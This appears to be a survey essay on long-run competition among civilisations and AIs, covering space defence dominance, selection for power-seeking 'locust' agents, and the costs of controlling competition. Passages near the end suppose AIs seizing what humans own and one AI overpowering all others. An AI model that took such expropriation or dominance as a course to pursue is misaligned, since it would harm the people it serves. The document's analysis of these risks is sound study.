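If whoever reaches a galaxy first owns it, much depends on whether they can keep it. A conflict is defence-dominant when holding resources takes much less effort than seizing them. Carlsmith says people keep telling him, with a confidence that astonishes him, that war in space is defence-dominant. He is not an expert on the physics and doesn't take the claim for granted.

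A commenter on Carlsmith's transcript put the chance of defence dominance at perhaps 80%. The commenter reasoned that things in space are far apart and hard to reach quickly, so whoever gets somewhere first can protect it with a small fraction of the resources there. At those odds, doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation. The commenter agreed that serious precautions would be needed if defence turned out to be weak, or while nobody was sure.

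The 20% seems too low even if the 80% is right, because defence dominance would not make locusts harmless. They could also defend whatever they reached first. If they won half the galaxies in a fair race, that half would be lost permanently. Strong defence protects good agents from conquest, but it also makes every locust victory in the race permanent, so even a small lead in speed matters more.

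The commenter also acknowledged that the most efficient structures in space might be soft targets, too large to dodge. A defender would have to do without them, so defence would take more resources than it seems to. A worse possibility is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and if somebody could push one region into a lower state, the change would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Based on what well-informed people had reported, the commenter guessed that there was about a 40% chance that agents in our universe could trigger it. They left it out of their definition of defence dominance because it wins nobody any resources. Another commenter thought it contradictory to believe both that defence is dominant and that vacuum decay might be possible to trigger. The definition is coherent, but it means that a galaxy could be impossible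 to conquer and still easy to destroy. A burner might have reason to trigger vacuum decay, but an expander would have little, since it would end the expansion.

Millidge made the most detailed case for defence in a November 2025 essay about an imagined war between two equally advanced civilisations, one filling the Milky Way and the other filling Andromeda. Lasers would arrive without warning, but because light has to travel both ways, the attacker would be aiming at where things were 5 million years earlier. The lasers could destroy stars' orbiting power stations and anything else on a predictable path, but would mostly miss habitats that moved at random. Projectiles at 0.9c could steer towards such habitats, but the defender might have up to 250,000 years' warning, and a small push would make them miss. Invasion ships would have to brake in full view and then fight an enemy with its whole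 industry at hand. Millidge writes that attacking a careful defender would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog", because it would have spread out into billions of moving habitats.

This answers the worry about soft targets, but the defender gives up efficient power stations around stars and the dense clusters of computers that would allow the fastest and most powerful minds. Millidge also thinks defence has only a small advantage between neighbouring solar systems, where weapons arrive within years. Shulman's two civilisations begin close together, so their most dangerous period may come before either has a galaxy to defend.

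Rob Wiblin retold the analysis and described its consequences in a June 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Whoever settles a galaxy first probably keeps it, so a land grab lasting a few million years could determine who owns what almost permanently. A paperclip maximizer would not invade its neighbours, because it would lose more paperclips than it gained. Wiblin makes an exception for an attacker that values destruction for its own sake, though other civilisations might see the attack and intervene.

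An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, lists nine faults in Millidge's reasoning but accepts the conclusion as probably right. Its main physical objection is that laser beams spread, producing a spot with a radius of about 1.22λL/D, where λ is the wavelength, L the distance and D the width of the emitter. At Andromeda's distance, an infrared laser 1,000 km wide, with a wavelength of a thousandth of a millimetre, would make a spot about 29 million km in radius, too wide to be useful as a weapon. The critique gives the required emitter width as 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ metres, but its own formula gives about 3 × 10¹¹ metres for a spot 100 km in radius. That is still enormous, about twice the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and the correction mostly helps the defender.

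Some of the other objections favour the attacker. Black holes bend light around themselves and can focus it, so they make poor shields. Magnetic sails let invaders brake without carrying fuel. The critique also includes an estimate that deflecting a million-tonne projectile would take about 10²⁰ joules, far more than a nudge. But at 0.9c such a projectile carries about 10²⁶ joules, so deflecting it would still take only about a millionth of the energy needed to launch it. The most important objection here is that Millidge assumes two equal sides, whereas a locust that had won the race would be much larger than its neighbours.

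### Threats against a rival that likes burning

Sandberg assumes in his report that nobody can take claimed resources by force, partly because a defender could threaten scorched earth. A defender that can turn matter into energy could destroy everything it owns before an invader took it. The invader would have spent resources on the war and gained none. Sandberg adds that invasion is therefore irrational unless the invader has goals other than resources.

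The threat should deter an expander that wants a galaxy as a base for further growth, because a cloud of waste heat is no use as a base. It would not deter a rival that wanted the galaxy burned and didn't mind who burned it. Such a rival might attack just to make the defender carry out the threat. Against it, good agents would have to rely on their physical defences.

Having to use up resources on war might not deter a locust for long either. While unclaimed galaxies remain, anything it uses in a siege can't go toward reaching them. That reason for restraint disappears once the reachable universe is full. The Eudaimonians would then stop racing and start building, while neighbouring locusts would have enormous stocks and little to do with them except burn them or attack. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 100 units of attack to overcome 1 unit of defence. The Eudaimonians could be safe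 from a locust of equal size by keeping a little over 1% of their resources for defence. If the locust had a hundred times their territory, even all their resources would only just be enough.

The Eudaimonians could also use their resources quickly, before anyone could take them. Shulman suggested this in the comments on his post, as a fallback if defence made it impossible to spread energy use over trillions of years. Sandberg cites an argument that most of the value of resources lies in using them in the far future, and that using them too early can reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. To avoid that loss, the Eudaimonians would have to hold out until cosmic expansion carried the locusts too far away to reach them, which Sandberg estimates would take roughly 100 billion years. Even then, locusts in the same gravitationally bound cluster of galaxies could still reach them.

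## A world of unrestrained competition and the cost of preventing it

Good agents wouldn't have to compete with locusts if nobody created any. Preventing anyone from creating them could take a frightening amount of control, so it matters how bad a world without that control would be. Carlsmith imagines a world under constant selection for agents that value power, growth and resources for their own sake. He thinks it could be terrible, though perhaps less bleak than people assume.

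### What selection removes

The pessimistic case rests partly on arithmetic. Suppose two lineages of digital minds start out equal, but one uses some of its resources on joy that doesn't help it grow, and so leaves 1% fewer descendants in each generation. After 500 generations, it makes up less than 1% of the population, even if nobody dislikes joy. If joy instead gave a lineage 1% more descendants, that lineage would come to make up almost the whole population.

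Many good things currently help whoever has them compete. Carlsmith expects strong enough selection to break this link, because whatever is best at gaining power is likely to be indifferent to joy, beauty and love. People often reply that competition produced us, along with everything we value. In a later interview with Forethought, he answered this objection with a story about fish. A small fish creates a bigger fish, which eats it. A middle-sized fish, itself a product of this process, must decide whether to create a bigger one. It can be glad that the process got as far as middle-sized fish and still want it to stop there.

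Greater intelligence might not help either. If there are moral truths, superintelligent locusts could discover them, and perhaps even care about them. Carlsmith compares this to mathematics, where being right usually brings power because science depends on mathematics. If mistakes in one branch brought more power, enough selection would produce minds that were brilliant at everything except that branch. Likewise, selection could produce minds that know what is good but care too little to act on it. The outcome would be better if competition ended early, while the winners still cared about what is good.

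Carlsmith pointed out at Mox that markets, which look like a counterexample, serve whoever can pay. Someone who thinks it is good for any agent to get what it wants could still welcome such a market, but would have to welcome it even if the rich customers were sadists. He added in the interview that capitalism relies on limits to violence. A firm may undercut a rival but not bomb its factory, so the success of markets is evidence for restrained competition.

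### What a locust world might keep

Real locusts are short-sighted, a cancer dies with the host it kills, and neither could build a spaceship. The locusts Carlsmith has in mind would probably have to be clever to beat clever rivals, so he expects godlike minds and intricate machines rather than the "grey goo" others picture, a mass of mindless replicators. He finds little comfort in intricate machinery itself and asks instead about the minds in charge.

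Locusts might be conscious. Suppose your brain were a computer made of gold. If somebody ran the same program on a silver computer, it would behave as you do and call itself conscious for the same reasons. No step in the program depends on the gold, so it would be odd if only the gold version were right. Carlsmith thinks this is good reason to believe machines can be conscious, though he admits that the step from gold brains to biological ones is harder. But a locust wouldn't run your program, and Carlsmith considers it wide open whether every mind that models itself and the world and can examine its own thoughts is conscious.

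A conscious world could still be miserable. Pleasure might come from agents getting what they want, but Carlsmith finds this link weaker. In the GovAI paper *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi suggests that selection for hard work could give digital minds more joy in their jobs or more fear of doing them badly, since either would get the work done.

Some people hope that beauty comes with function, as it seems to in a gazelle. Carlsmith replies that missiles aren't very beautiful, and factories are only "okay". Cooperation has an obvious use, so some kind of friendship might survive among agents that can help or hurt each other. Kindness to the weak is much less useful, because the weak can do little in return.

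A locust world might at least be varied. A universe of paperclips repels people partly because it is all the same, and a utilitarian universe of identical happy minds has the same fault. Constant competition could produce something like an ecosystem, with new strategies appearing all the time. An audience member wondered whether it might also contain good things that we haven't thought of. Carlsmith doubted that anything so specific would arise by accident, unless what we value on reflection is closely tied to what evolution favours.

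Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit who saw evolution as divine progress towards an "Omega point", held the extreme version of that hope. As Carlsmith tells it, Teilhard thought an asteroid couldn't wipe us out because God clearly wants us to reach that point. Carlsmith didn't like Teilhard's book. He compares the result of unrestrained competition to nature today, which some people love and others find horrifying, and points out that locusts would still have wars. He thinks a very bad result is plausible enough that we shouldn't simply let such competition happen.

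### Millidge's case for competition

Millidge gave the fullest contrary case on 3 December 2025, in a keynote at the second post-AGI workshop in San Diego. He considers a future in which perhaps trillions of AIs compete and none takes over. He uses plankton to argue against the usual fear that these AIs would all turn into identical maximisers of power. Plankton have competed fiercely for a very long time in an ocean that looks much the same everywhere, yet no super-plankton has replaced the rest.

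Many types of plankton coexist partly because energy spent on one ability isn't available for another, so no organism can be best at everything. Another reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a strategy's success depends on how common it is. When one type spreads, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. Carlsmith similarly remarks that competitiveness is not a single scale. But as Millidge acknowledges, plankton presumably have no values. Their variety suggests that a uniform future is less likely, but it doesn't show that a varied one would contain anything good.

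Millidge argues that human values came from competition, because groups that cooperate beat individuals that don't. Affection helps animals that rely on each other, and play and curiosity help them learn. Anger leads them to punish cheats, and envy helps to stop any of them from becoming too powerful. Human cultures built ideas such as honour and justice on top of these drives, and later liberalism, which lets people who disagree work together. Millidge thinks AI societies might arrive at similar values for similar reasons. He is less hopeful about slack, the spare resources that let agents avoid competing, because he thinks agents without pressure mostly drift towards things nobody values.

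Cooperation evolves only under certain conditions. Agents need roughly equal power, so that the others can jointly restrain any one of them. They need something to gain from each other, enough communication to make deals, and some way of dealing with cheats. They also have to meet again and remember what happened last time. Suppose, for example, two agents each earn 3 a round by cooperating. Either can earn 5 once by cheating, after which cooperation ends and both earn 1 a round. If the chance of another round is always p, an agent can expect to earn 3/(1 − p) in total by cooperating and 5 + p/(1 − p) by cheating. Cooperation earns more only if p is above one half.

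Millidge's last condition is limited computing power. A rule such as "do not steal" is a shortcut for agents that can't work out, case by case, whether stealing would benefit them. An AI that could work this out every time wouldn't need the rule. Such AIs might still cooperate, even forever, without having what moral philosophers call values.

AIs could break the other conditions too. One AI might become stronger than all the others combined, though being stronger than any single rival would not be enough. AIs that each want only one thing may have less to trade than humans, who want many. They might merge instead of bargaining, which would make it unclear who the separate agents are. If they could read each other's minds, cheating might disappear, along with the need for values that exist to prevent it.

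Some of these changes would make cooperation easier, which is why Millidge suspects that AIs may be "hyper-cooperators". Empires stop growing partly because generals rebel and officials keep the taxes. An AI could send copies of itself in place of generals and officials. Minds might also combine into much larger ones, as cells combined into animals. To attract willing members, a combined mind would have to offer values that many different minds could accept. It would also need defences against parts that started reproducing for themselves, as cancer cells do.

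### Cooperation without friendship

A commenter on Millidge's transcript objected that behaving like a friend because it is useful is different from caring about friendship for its own sake. Someone who cooperates out of habit will drop the habit once it stops being useful, just as people change how they walk when they put on high heels. The commenter cares whether real friendship lasts into the distant future, and doesn't count cooperation from habit or calculation as friendship. A clever AI could see the benefits of cooperating or exploring without feeling affection or curiosity.

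Others asked who would be included. One commenter wrote that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but a world with only companies would be dead. Another pointed to how humans have treated other species. Even when dealings are repeated, an AI may gain more by seizing what humans own than by trading with them. Suppose a human can offer an AI 0.1 a round in trade, and the AI could instead seize everything the human owns, worth 5. Even compared with trading forever, the AI gains more by seizing the 5 if it can invest it at more than 2% a round. A coalition of other AIs might punish the theft, but only if they had some reason to protect humans.

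Millidge largely accepted these points. He said that competition doesn't always produce goodness, but that it can, and that it did in human evolution. Cooperation might be a common outcome but exclude humans and not reflect the values we think of as good. Carlsmith is similarly uncertain about the locust world. Millidge suggested aligning as many AIs as possible, so that they could band together against a paperclip maximizer, and connecting human brains to the AI economy. The first suggestion would itself restrain competition, because the coalition would stop a rival from competing freely.

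### What prevention would require

To keep locusts from winning, a civilisation has to stop anyone from creating them or stop them from growing strong enough to matter. That might mean forbidding certain kinds of mind, or limiting reproduction, expansion into space, weapons, or even technological progress. This reminds Carlsmith of Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because a prophecy said one of them would overthrow him. Some of this control may be necessary anyway, for instance to stop people from building minds that love cruelty or spreading technologies that could destroy everything.

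An audience member at Mox asked whether it would be enough to ban locusts and leave everybody else alone. Carlsmith agreed that the problem gets easier when fewer kinds of values are dangerous. But a ban on locusts would not stop a ruthless rival that wanted paperclips, and he would still want to check each of the other ways good agents might lose, such as by refusing to lie or exploit workers.

It may also be hard to say who is a locust. Another questioner expected the first ones to be only half-locusts and asked how to think about them. Carlsmith answered that the same reasoning applies to anything that pushes agents in that direction. An agent that comes to enjoy gaining resources for its own sake may gain more of them, so selection could gradually turn resources from a means into an end. He mentioned the philosopher Nick Land's view that capitalism is already doing this. If the law set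 a limit on how locust-like an agent could be, the agents just within it would have the advantage and good reason to lobby for moving it.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk argued that space would need good government even if colonies were easy to defend, because nobody could then invade a colony to stop it from torturing its inhabitants. The rules would therefore have to be in place before the probes left.

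### Whether anyone could do it

Assadi considers when humanity could avoid an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were worse fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but there were more of them, so they won the fights over land, and eventually nearly everybody farmed even though nobody had chosen this for humanity.

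Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage so large that each community can ignore its competitors. If this future is unavoidable without at least one of them, its probability is at least the chance that all three fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, that minimum is one in eight. For the minimum to fall below 1%, each safeguard would have to be about 79% likely to hold under the same condition. The true probability could be higher, since a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. These figures are not probabilities of disaster, because Assadi leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be bad.

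AGI could make control more feasible. AI systems don't have to age or die, they can correct errors in their copies, and people could reset them if their goals drifted. Rival powers might build robots together to enforce their treaties. But each side would have to trust the other's engineering, which is risky. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote warhead inspection software that looked correct to expert readers but secretly accepted fakes. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material.

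Coordination doesn't always need a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey agreed to limit licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved one spot along each day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. They monitored each other, which was easier because they were neighbours and could see each other's boats. Colonies in different galaxies would not have that advantage.

Control would also have to last. A world government that survived for a million years would cover only a tiny fraction of the time the Earth can support life. Carlsmith thinks control is harder still because selection happens at many levels at once, among ideas and institutions inside a society as well as between societies. Even a ruler with no rivals would still have a changing civilisation to govern. Some pessimists think that stopping selection at every level would take what he called "fractal totalitarianism"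 in the interview with Forethought. Carlsmith replies that it may be enough to restrain a few kinds of competition, as governments do today. He also thinks futurists are too quick to assume that advanced technology will let people shape the world however they like and keep it that way.

### The dangers of control

Carlsmith warns that people who call for more control may get a worse version than the one they picture, which is usually one they would design themselves. The control they get could be totalitarian, or merely incompetent and stagnant, like a guild that keeps out more capable people.

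Tyranny might be especially stable if it covered the whole world. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that such a regime could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its rulers would have no outside society to show them a better way of life. Stagnation could help it last, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule for rulers to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten them. Assadi is also unsure how much anyone could do to restrain competition. If competition shapes history more than leaders do, their efforts to restrain it may not have much effect. He thinks coordination among many powers may be more promising than a world government.

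Robin Hanson is suspicious of the impulse to restrain competition. In his blog post *The Past and Future of Good and Evil*, he traces it to our forager ancestors, who used norms and group decisions to protect shared values from dangerous competition. He thinks modern wealth and peace have let us drift back towards their attitudes. This could explain why restraint appeals to people so strongly, but it doesn't show whether competition really would destroy what they value.

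Carlsmith doesn't want to preserve present values either. He told Forethought that our morality is incoherent and badly applied, and that civilisation needs to be able to learn things it won't like. Competition is part of how it has learned so far, so banning all competition would lock in present values and institutions for a very long time. In a later Forethought episode, the ethics blogger Matthew Adelstein argued that locking in current human values would be a catastrophe, and that not steering at all would be barely better. He would rather build AIs that we trust to do moral philosophy, but he warned that people could still lock in something mediocre if they reject whatever conclusions seem weird to them.

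### Rivals from elsewhere

A civilisation that restrained itself could still meet one that hadn't. When an audience member raised this, Carlsmith conceded that good agents would probably lose to fully grown alien power maximisers, or get stuck in arms races with them. He isn't very worried, because he guesses that life is extremely rare and that there may be nobody else within reach, but he admits that people with more elaborate arguments for expecting aliens could be right. Assadi mentions in a footnote that the problem would recur whenever two civilisations met, but doesn't discuss it further.

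The danger from outsiders depends on what the civilisation has restricted. If it has only forbidden locust-like minds, it can keep its weapons and go on improving its technology, but if it has also stopped expanding and arming, it has given up what it would need to defend itself. It could keep a strong army in case aliens come, but then whoever commands that army could become a tyrant.

### Where Carlsmith comes down

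One questioner said this sounded like what liberal democracies already do with capitalism, which is to limit competition in particular places. Carlsmith agreed that he wasn't departing far from that, and said the true answer is sometimes boring. He was more interested in whether values are as separate from intelligence and power as his argument assumes.

Carlsmith has also grown uneasy about his framing of the problem. He ended the talk with Louise Glück's poem "Witchgrass", spoken by a weed that a gardener blames for the death of flowers. In the November interview he said that "locust" suggests a pest to exterminate, when agents may differ only in how much they value power for its own sake. He wants bargains to include these agents where possible. The same month he talked to the podcaster Daniel Faggella about what should come after humanity. According to the description of The Trajectory's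 *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, his answer was a wiser civilisation that uses AI to think more clearly, rather than a single superior being.

In the interview with Forethought, Carlsmith called some of the possible restrictions disturbing and said that the right amount of steering is somewhere in the middle. He concludes in the talk that the best futures would need a good deal of restraint on competition, at least where locusts are concerned, despite the many risks.
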